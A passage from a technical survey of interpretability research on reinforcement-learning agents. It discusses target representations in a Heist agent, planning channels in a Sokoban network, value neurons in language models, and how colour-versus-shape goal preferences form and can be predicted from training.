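| The top-right 5×5 area, cheese there as in training | 90% | 60% |

Both readers expected the most agreement in familiar states. They differed most about decision squares, where the two heads could favour different goals.

Turner and colleagues have not published a measure of how often the policy and value heads agree, though they listed it among the results they hoped to release later. The closest evidence comes from CoinRun, where the policy and value head of Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured different moves at a permeable wall. The maze would be a better place to measure agreement, because researchers can put the mouse on every free square and compare the two outputs directly. Any score would need a suitable baseline. In a corridor with two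 ways to go, a random choice would agree with the value head half the time, so 75% would be only modest agreement.

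## How one network represents several targets

The mouse in the maze looked for only one kind of object, and 11 channels in its network tracked that object's location. An agent with several kinds of target could have separate channels for each, or use the same channels for all of them. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examined an agent that plays Heist, a Procgen game in which the player needs keys to reach a gem. From the middle of the agent's network onwards, the same channels represented every target, but activated at different levels for different targets.

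### The game and the agent

A full Heist level has a blue, a green and a red lock, which the agent must open in that order with keys of matching colours. Simpler levels have fewer keys or none. Only stealing the gem counts towards the score (*EnvGen*, 2024), so a key is useful only for the lock it opens. The colours of the walls and background change from level to level (*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, 2023).

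The student trained a small network with the five-convolution design from *Understanding RL Vision*, using PPO for about 800 million steps and saving 60 checkpoints. The program generated unlimited new levels because the small network did not learn a successful policy from a fixed set of a few hundred levels. The finished agent averaged a reward of 9.99, where the gem is worth 10.

### Keys that open nothing

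The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks, placing the gem and the three keys in separate arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. It generally kept to the order it had followed in training: blue, green, red, gem.

The cross maze combines familiar features in a new way, with keys but no locks. In training, a visible key always had a lock to open, and in levels without keys the agent went directly to the gem. Collecting the keys in order and then taking the gem was therefore the right policy in every level. The picture of the maze shows that there are no locks, but training never rewarded the agent for using that information when keys were present. Langosco and colleagues had found a similar habit in their chest-opening agent, which kept collecting keys it had no use for.

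The habit reduces the agent's return only slightly. Suppose each arm is 10 steps long and the discount factor is 0.999. Going straight to the gem is worth $10 \times 0.999^{10} \approx 9.90$. Collecting all three keys first takes 70 steps in total and is worth $10 \times 0.999^{70} \approx 9.32$. Even if the agent had met such mazes in training, training would have put only weak pressure on it to change.

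The agent values the blue key above the gem in the behavioural sense, but this doesn't show that its value head assigns the key a higher value. The student recorded which object the agent collected, not the value output, and an accurate value head would predict the return from this policy, about 9.32 in the example. Someone who knew the training levels but nothing about the network's features could have guessed that the agent would go for the blue key, since that had been the right first move whenever a blue key was in view.

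### Swapping the object at the end of a corridor

To see how the network distinguishes its targets, the student put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and let the policy play once. At each step, the student made four versions of the picture, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end of one arm. Everything else, including the agent's position, was the same, so any difference in the activations had to come from the object. This method, which the student calls a parallel rollout, is a counterfactual intervention like those in Crafter, but it measures the effect inside the network instead of at the value output.

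The student averaged each channel over all its positions and plotted the average as the agent moved. Instead of one channel responding to blue keys and another to gems, many channels gave four curves of nearly the same shape at different heights. To compare the shapes, the student used the correlation between the curves for two objects, $x_t$ and $y_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)(y_t - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}}$$

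If one curve is the other plus a constant, $r$ is exactly 1. The correlations averaged 0.956 in conv3a, a later convolutional layer, and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a.

These correlations are less informative than they look because the walls and the agent's movements were identical in all four versions. A channel that ignored the object would also give matching curves. The evidence for a shared code is the gap between the curves, which shows that the same channel responds to all four objects, but by different amounts.

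The gap is also ambiguous, because the strength of the activation might represent how much of the level remains rather than which object is at the end of the corridor. In training, each target always coincided with a particular stage of the game. A blue key still on the board meant that the level had barely begun, and a gem with no keys left meant that it was almost over.

### Regions still to be visited

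The student tracked the average activation of the most variable channels over whole episodes and found that it jumped each time the agent collected something, which gave some support to this second reading. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end.

Maps of the individual channels showed strongly negative activations along the corridors that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the activations around that key went from strongly negative to nearly zero. The student calls this spatial gating. A channel's average activation therefore depends on how much of the maze still has strongly negative activations.

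To test whether the marks affect behaviour, the student returned to the cross maze and fixed the activations at zero in three of its four regions, leaving the picture and the walls unchanged. The agent went to the remaining region in 100% of tests. In the student's example, it ignored the blue key and took the green one.

The student then shuffled the objects among the arms. The agent still avoided whichever regions had been set to zero, so the marks refer to places rather than objects. The student also discarded channels one at a time and found a set of 13, out of the layer's 32, that was enough to keep the agent out of a region every time. Removing one more channel from that set reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

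The student proposes that negative activations suppress future objectives until their turn comes. The clamping test fits better with a simpler account, in which negative activations mark places worth going to. If they suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent to that objective, but it kept the agent away. Both accounts might be true if different channels have different functions, but a test on whole regions can't show whether they do.

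This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, partly because zero is an ordinary value for these activations. Setting a region to zero may still create an unusual combination, because the later layers receive the values of a finished region when the earlier layers have just processed a picture with a key in it.

### Adding the same number everywhere

If the average level matters, then shifting it should change the agent's target. The student added one number, $\beta$, to every activation in a layer, so that for channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$

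$$A'_k(i,j) = A_k(i,j) + \beta$$

This edit uses a single number for the whole layer, while the cheese vector needed a separate number for each activation. In the cross maze, the edit worked much better than steering vectors built for particular objects.

| Layer | Offset $\beta$ | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
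| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best found | Gem, 50% |

The agent could still navigate. At the most extreme offsets it more often collected nothing, but overall it kept reaching objects at a fairly high rate.

Spatial gating could explain the green key. A positive offset raises the channel's average, as collecting the blue key normally does, and the agent then goes for the next target in the sequence. But the offset reproduces only the average of a later stage, not its pattern. Suppose a channel has 100 positions, with 40 marked at −10 and the rest at zero, for an average of −4. Collecting a key resets 15 of the marked positions to zero and brings the average to −2.5. Adding 1.5 to every position produces the same average, but leaves all 40 marks in place at −8.5 and raises the empty positions to +1.5.

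The red key is harder to explain. It comes after the green one, so a larger positive offset should lead to it, yet in conv4a the agent chose it most often with a negative offset. In conv2a, reaching it took a positive offset. The student suggests that the signal may wrap around somehow, and acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object. The agent also rarely reached the gem in conv4a (3% of trials), although half the trials ended with it when the student edited the first layer. Perhaps an early edit acts before the network has combined the objects into a sequence.

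In the test maze, the student varied where the objects lay within their arms. If each object stayed in the same arm across trials, an offset that favoured one arm would look the same as an offset that favoured the object in it. The shuffled mazes ruled out this ambiguity for the clamping test.

### What probes and sparse autoencoders added

The student also trained linear probes to read from each layer which object was the current target and which direction the agent should move.

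| Correct readings of | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction to move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The layers labelled "fc" are fully connected, and results between 20% and 25% are about chance level. The student concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less clear because the direction was already almost as readable in conv3a as in any later layer.

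Two of the low scores are puzzling. The agent almost always reaches the gem using the last layer's output, so that layer must encode the right direction in some form, even if this probe didn't find it. In conv1a, the probe on the whole layer did no better than guessing, but single channels detected particular objects with over 90% accuracy (five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem). A probe on the whole layer could do just as well at the same task by ignoring every other channel, so either the two measurements tested different things, such as whether a blue key is present and whether it is the next target, or the larger probe had too many inputs to fit properly.

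The first layer, at any rate, does have dedicated detectors. The sharing begins later, after the network has combined their signals.

A channel can respond to several objects simply because the network has more features than channels, so features have to share channels. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a longer list, can sometimes separate these mixtures. The student trained five on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. When the rewritten activations replaced the originals, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a, so the autoencoders had lost almost nothing that the agent's performance depended on.

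The autoencoders did not produce a separate feature for each object. In a maze with the four objects at the ends of different arms, the student set one channel or one autoencoder feature to a chosen value at a single position and recorded where the agent went. Individual features, like individual channels, could redirect the agent towards several different objects, depending on the value. Most of the successful values were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the results show how the later weights would process signals that may never occur in play.

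The autoencoders' failure to find separate features is weaker evidence that the sharing is genuine than the student takes it to be. An autoencoder with 128 features for 32 channels can reproduce the layer almost perfectly by using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. Its features would then necessarily show the same patterns as the channels. The more strictly training limits the number of active features, the less freely the autoencoder can do this. The gating also works through patterns that extend along a corridor, and none of these autoencoders' features could represent such a pattern because they handled each position separately.

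Sparse autoencoders have found features with simpler descriptions in other agents. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, reports human-interpretable features in a network trained on a simple task. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that has to work out a hidden rule for sorting shapes into buckets. One feature is active early in an episode when the agent tries putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that is right under one rule and wrong under another. A different feature is active when the agent correctly puts squares in bucket 2. So the lack of such features in the Heist agent isn't a general property of reinforcement learning.

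### Shared or dedicated channels

The comparison with the maze mouse can't establish whether agents with one target develop dedicated channels and agents with several targets share them, though the student cautiously suggests that they do. The mouse had only one kind of target, so a channel that follows the cheese looks dedicated even if the network would have used it for other objects too. The networks also differ in other ways. The mouse's has three times as many convolutional layers and trained on a fixed set of mazes, while the Heist agent's trained on an unlimited supply.

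A network sometimes represents several things separately. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies separate groups of channels for moving up, down, left and right in an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, alongside others that combine several directions.

Other agents may be harder to steer. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes attempts to redirect an agent in Craftax, a game with many more tasks than Heist. Editing the agent's activations had little success, and changing a few of its weights worked better.

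The Heist findings come from one game and one compact network, and most of them from a single checkpoint. Spatial gating also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed as training continued. Channels might also have different roles in a network retrained from different random weights.

The most useful next experiment would keep the same network but randomise the order of the keys in each level, so that the colour of the next key no longer indicated how much of the level remained. Channels whose activation still differed by colour would be representing the object, while channels whose activation rose with each key collected, whatever its colour, would be representing progress. Training the mouse's larger network several times on the same levels would then show how much depends on the network's design. The answer also matters for unfamiliar objects. A purple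 key might activate the shared channels about as strongly as the green key does, in which case the agent could treat it as a green key or as a sign that it had already collected the blue key.

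## Value signals used for planning inside a policy network

A trained actor-critic agent doesn't need its value head to act, unless it also searches ahead as strong Go and chess programs do. Its policy might still use its own estimates to compare options. The best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game that rewards thinking many moves ahead. Researchers have found plans in the network's activations and worked out much of how it builds them, including why it keeps one plan and drops another.

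### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The player loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

The network, called DRC, has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Unlike most of the agents discussed so far, it has a memory, because each layer carries activations from one move to the next. Before every move, the network runs all three layers three times, feeding the last layer's output back into the first. A signal can therefore pass through nine layers of computation before the network outputs action probabilities and a value.

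In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one of these networks for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. When they made it wait six steps before its first move, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by 4.7%. Without this wait, the agent often walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. The wait eliminated about 75% of these early circles, so most of them probably give the network time to compute.

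### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network of the same design and used linear probes to look for plans in it. For each square of the grid, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either probe can also predict "never". Each probe reads only one layer's 32 activations at that square, yet both did far better than probes given the raw observation. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, form paths that link particular boxes to particular targets. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

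To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. A probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and adding that list to the activations $g$ at a square,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

pushes the network towards that answer. The team added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

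| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These were simple, handmade levels. In hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited single steps of the plan and changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions. Edits tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. The network evidently doesn't carry out every plan written into it, which suggests that something in it also checks plans.

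### How a plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the mechanism in Taufeeque and colleagues' network, down to individual weights. The network stores its plan in channels for different directions. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. When the researchers erased the information these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

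Let $p_d(x)$ be the plan's activation for direction $d$ at square $x$, and let $x-d$ and $x+d$ be the squares behind and ahead. Leaving out many details, one round of computation is roughly

$$p_d(x) \leftarrow f\Big(k\,p_d(x-d) + k\,p_d(x+d) + \text{turns} + \text{objects} - c\sum_{d' \neq d} p_{d'}(x)\Big)$$

where $f$ keeps the result within a fixed range. The "objects" term starts paths at boxes and targets and contributes negative numbers at walls. The two terms with $k$ extend a path by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The "turns" term lets a path change direction, but its weights are smaller, so paths go straight where they can. The last term makes directions compete, so that the strongest one at a square suppresses the others. A second set of channels, for moves more than about ten steps away, is exempt from this competition. It can store a later push across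 a square that another box will cross first.

One plan in a 20-by-20 level shows how these parts work together:

1. Activations spread forwards from a box and backwards from a target.
2. The path from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. Going straight has the larger weights, so that option wins.
3. The path meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.
4. The activation at the second wall becomes negative. The same weights that extended the path now carry the negative number back along it.
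5. The straight option weakens at the junction and the turn takes over. The new path meets the one coming from the box, which completes a workable route.

The researchers tested the fourth step by forcing the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network then kept the bad path and planned a route through the wall. They also examined squares in 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for near moves. The lower figure is to be expected, because activations in the near-move channels also become negative through competition.

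### Whether this counts as a value

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares these activations to a $Q$ function. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the direction with the highest activation. Unlike the values of a $Q$ function, though, the activations don't predict how much reward will follow.

The clearest evidence comes from a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. When the researchers started the network with both paths partly drawn in its memory, each two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. If each square takes one step and this is the last box, the discount of 0.97 used in training makes the short path worth about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5, so an accurate $Q$ function would choose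 the short path in both cases. The network normally prefers short paths only because it finishes drawing them sooner, which is a good proxy for length as long as no path starts partly drawn.

Taufeeque and colleagues had already searched for a separate value for each plan and found none. A linear probe that read the whole grid reproduced the value head's output with an $R^2$ of at least 0.977. Probes that read one square at a time reached between 0.41 and 0.79, and their outputs didn't seem to correspond to the values of different plans. The team suspects the whole-grid probe counts the squares the agent has yet to cross, which in Sokoban almost determines the return. With one box left, the value is about 7.5 if the level will take 10 more steps and about 4.6 if it will take 20.

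The later study likewise suggests that the value head counts active squares in the plan. If so, the accuracy of its estimate for an unfamiliar level depends on the accuracy of the plan, and a planned route through a wall would raise the value as much as a real one. Someone could test this by drawing false paths in the plan channels and recording the value output.

The policy therefore has an internal signal that partly functions as a value, since it determines which plan the policy keeps. But the signal doesn't estimate return, and one couldn't use it to compare a plan that incurs small penalties with one that incurs large ones.

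### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues give examples of plans in several kinds of unfamiliar level. The network still linked boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and when a new wall blocked its planned route, it found another. It also made plans in levels that contained no agent, though some of these plans later vanished. The team chose these examples as illustrations and doesn't give success rates for them.

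The network's final layers accept only the 10-by-10 grid used in training. To test it on larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe that reads the next action from the plan. The probe agreed with the original output on 77.9% of moves in medium-difficulty levels. In tests on levels designed by people, the network solved 45% of those that fit within the training size, 19% of those that exceeded it in one dimension and 13% of those that exceeded it in both. Larger levels are often harder in other ways too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

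A zigzag corridor does this better because it is easy to understand and can be extended to any length. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on all larger ones, no matter how long it waited before starting.

The network fails in large levels because the plan's activations fade as a path gets longer. If each square keeps 90% of the strength of the one before, 21% is left after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Training never corrected this because paths in small levels end before the signal gets too weak.

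This explanation suggested a repair. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level traced above, which it had previously failed. Scaling all the network's weights didn't work as well. In the toy example, the repair raises 90% to 108%, so the signal no longer fades. It also shows why too much scaling could be harmful, since bad paths would persist as well. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop. (The main text of the paper gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing.)

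A repair that follows from the proposed mechanism is stronger evidence for it than an explanation fitted afterwards. The same kinds of channel and extension weights appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including how the network switches between boxes and why moving the agent by one square can change the plan it chooses. In one level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target and never stops.

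### Why a procedure can extend further, and where it stops

A value head that relies on stored features must have learned how value varies over every distance it will encounter, whereas a procedure needs only a rule for computing one square's value from the next, which it can apply as often as necessary. A network that learned to multiply a coin's value by 0.99 for each step away from it would therefore avoid the straight-line errors described earlier.

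Small errors in the rule also compound with each step. If the network learned 0.985 instead of 0.99, its value at 10 steps would be 0.86 instead of 0.90, which might barely affect its play in training. At 300 steps, its value would be less than a quarter of the correct one. The fading plans in Sokoban are an error of this kind.

A more basic limit is that the procedure depends on the network recognising what is on each square. All the unfamiliar levels above were made by adding, removing or rearranging familiar objects. If a new kind of obstacle didn't produce the negative activations that walls do, the network could plan a path through it. A new object that gave a reward would start a path only if the network responded to it as it does to a target.

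The network's first two layers are purely linear, so its initial response to a new object is unusually easy to work out. Each object is a single coloured pixel, so one with a colour halfway between a box's and a target's would contribute exactly the average of what those two contribute. The later layers are nonlinear, which makes the final plan much harder to predict. If crossing a new type of floor carried ten times the usual penalty, nothing in the known mechanism would lead the network to avoid it.

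### Value signals in language models

Some reinforcement-learning methods for training language models have no value head. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Any estimate of future success in such a model must be elsewhere in the network.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates. They define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will go on to get the question right. They trained a small network to predict this value from one layer's activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The network's accuracy stayed about the same with fewer than 1% of the activations left. They call these "value neurons". Many of the same value neurons appeared in a model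 before and after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't have created them all.

In one model, setting the top 1% of value neurons in an early layer to zero reduced its score on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, and the model's recall of facts changed little. But this doesn't show that the model uses these neurons as values, since damaging anything that reasoning depends on would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and note that the neurons may simply be ones with large activations.

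They also tested whether the value signal transfers by training the predictor on one set of maths problems, MATH500, and applying it to another, GSM8K, before the model had written any of its answer. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher value 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone achieved 66.1%, and asking the model how confident it was achieved 64.0%. The advantage over question length is small, and the test covered only one model and two sets of maths problems. The result is evidence that the signal extends to new questions of a familiar kind, but not whether it would work on a different kind of task.

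## Predicting choices between objects an agent has never met

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The yellow line had appeared in random places during training, so the agent could not rely on position, unlike in CoinRun. The agent seems to prefer colour to shape, and one might expect any agent with the same training to share that preference.

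### Colour, shape and what the network sees

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first checked what the agent could see. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the red line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels in size. Because the agent often couldn't see the line, the 89% is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems.

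The researchers then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They tested each one on 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

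The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, and several had no preference. But when the line was green, many agents chose it. A simple preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

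Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives the picture, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid barely detects a red line, so the gem is its only target. An agent that relies on the red grid barely detects a green line. On this account, the agents that chose the green line had learned to use the green grid. The yellow gem also shows up in that grid, so shape may have influenced their choice too.

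The original backgrounds were not equally bright in all three colours, which could explain why agents chose green lines more often than red ones. The researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the difference mostly disappeared. About as many of these agents preferred the red line as the green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines helped to predict whether it would choose a yellow gem over a red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

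That leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. A further experiment fits the explanation poorly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. An agent that looked for anything bright in the red grid would have favoured neither, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for the split.

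### How much depends on the seed

To look for rarer differences, the team trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

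With so many agents and tests, some odd results will arise by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one agent's apparently circular preferences as chance because all of them lay between 45% and 50%. But a percentage measured over 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so chance in the testing can't explain the strong preferences.

These results limit how well we can predict an agent's choices from a description of its training. The 100 agents trained on black backgrounds differed only in their seed, so a forecast that ignores the seed would be the same for all of them, and wrong for about half of those with a clear preference between the red and green lines. The seed is part of an agent's history too, but nobody knows how to work out its effect without running the training.

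### Are the choices consistent?

Forecasts may still be useful on average despite differences between seeds. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made the most direct attempt so far to predict an agent's choices from its training. Their mazes were 8 by 8 squares, and the network received each square as 16 by 16 pixels. The agent's reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible training goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

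Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps of PPO with one fixed goal. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy per red or black goal. They left out blue second goals because blue and red play equivalent roles in the input. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For their predictive model, they added agents that had trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that gave no reward, which brought the total to 298.

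The tests used 24 objects, some of them green and some shaped like a circle or a hollow diamond. No earlier goal had been green or had either shape, though some distractors had been green. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent with one another. As a test, Brown and Young assumed that each agent gives every object $A$ a score $V_A$ and chooses between two objects with probability

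$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, and the Elo ratings of chess players use the same formula on a different scale. It is a strong assumption because the differences have to add up. If an agent chooses $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time, each difference is 1. The difference between $A$ and $C$ must then be 2, so the agent must choose $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time.

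The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties. Most of an agent's preferences therefore fit a single ranking. This doesn't show that the network contains such a ranking, because an agent drawn to certain colours and shapes with fixed strengths would also choose consistently. The predictions are also based on the agent's other choices in novel states, not yet on its training.

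### What earlier training leaves behind

The scores show that the shape of an agent's goal usually affected its choices between other objects more than the goal's colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

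The general lean towards shape is the opposite of the colour bias that Langosco and colleagues found. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) also reports a colour bias, in agents that had learned equal numbers of colour words and shape words. Evidently, no general rule predicts which of the two an agent will follow. One likely reason for the difference is that objects in the original maze were only a few pixels in size, which can hardly show a shape. The networks and tasks also differed.

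Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents whose goals had included more distinct features also pursued more of the test objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training interfered with the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, but valued red more. It could already find red crosses by looking for red, so the second stage taught it little about the shape. This effect resembles gradient starvation, and because of it, agents trained on two such goals often valued crosses much less when the cross came second than when it came first.

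### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young turned these observations into a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent variables, which represent the agent's preferences but are not measured in the network. The method simulates how training would change these variables and uses the result to predict the agent's choices.

Describe each object by a list $x$ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for the features it has and a 0 for the rest. Let $w$ be the latent variables and $S$ a 10-by-10 table of weights. The value of an object is

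$$V(x) = x \cdot S w$$

In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)} + e^{V(b)} + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. These are values in the behavioural sense, since Brown and Young fitted them to choices and did not use the output of the agents' value heads.

Now simulate a stage of training with goal $g$ and no distractor. The model's probability of reaching the goal is $p = 1/(1+e^{-V(g)})$, and training increases

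$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. To see how $w$ changes, apply the chain rule in three steps:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = 1 + \tau \log\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau V(g), \qquad \frac{dp}{dV} = p(1-p), \qquad \nabla_w V(g) = S^\top g$$

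Multiplying them gives

$$\nabla_w J = \big(1 - \tau V(g)\big)\, p(1-p)\, S^\top g$$

Every update therefore points along $S^\top g$, and the updates stop when $V(g) = 1/\tau$. If a stage runs until then, the latent variables end at

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - V_{\text{old}}(g)}{\lVert S^\top g \rVert^2}\, S^\top g$$

The settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the formula moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. This move is a projection, so training on several goals in turn is a series of projections. The second stage moves $w$ in only one direction and leaves the parts at right angles to it unchanged, so old preferences can persist. If the first stage has already raised the value of the second goal, $w$ has only a short distance left to move and the new feature gains little weight.

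The change in any other object's value follows directly. With $K = SS^\top$,

$$V_{\text{new}}(x) = V_{\text{old}}(x) + \big(1/\tau - V_{\text{old}}(g)\big)\, \frac{x \cdot K g}{g \cdot K g}$$

The table $K$ measures similarity between features. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature carries over, and the others show how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. When there is a distractor, the update also pushes $w$ away from the distractor's features, which partly cancels the push toward any features it shares with the goal.

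The model resembles the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning, in which learning also slows as the prediction approaches the outcome. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light later added to the tone. Similarly, an agent that already seeks red learns little about the shape of a red cross.

The method needs 57 numbers before it can predict anything: 55 entries in $S$, the setting $\tau$, and a common starting value for the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted a single set of these numbers to the recorded choices of all 298 agents. The forecasts therefore rely on earlier tests in novel states, as with the regression for the maze mouse's decision squares.

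### The same two goals in a different order

The fitted numbers can be used by hand to compare two agents with the same goals in opposite orders. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so a goal's value settles at 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches it 81% of the time when it is the only object. The fitted similarities between three of the features are:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
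| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

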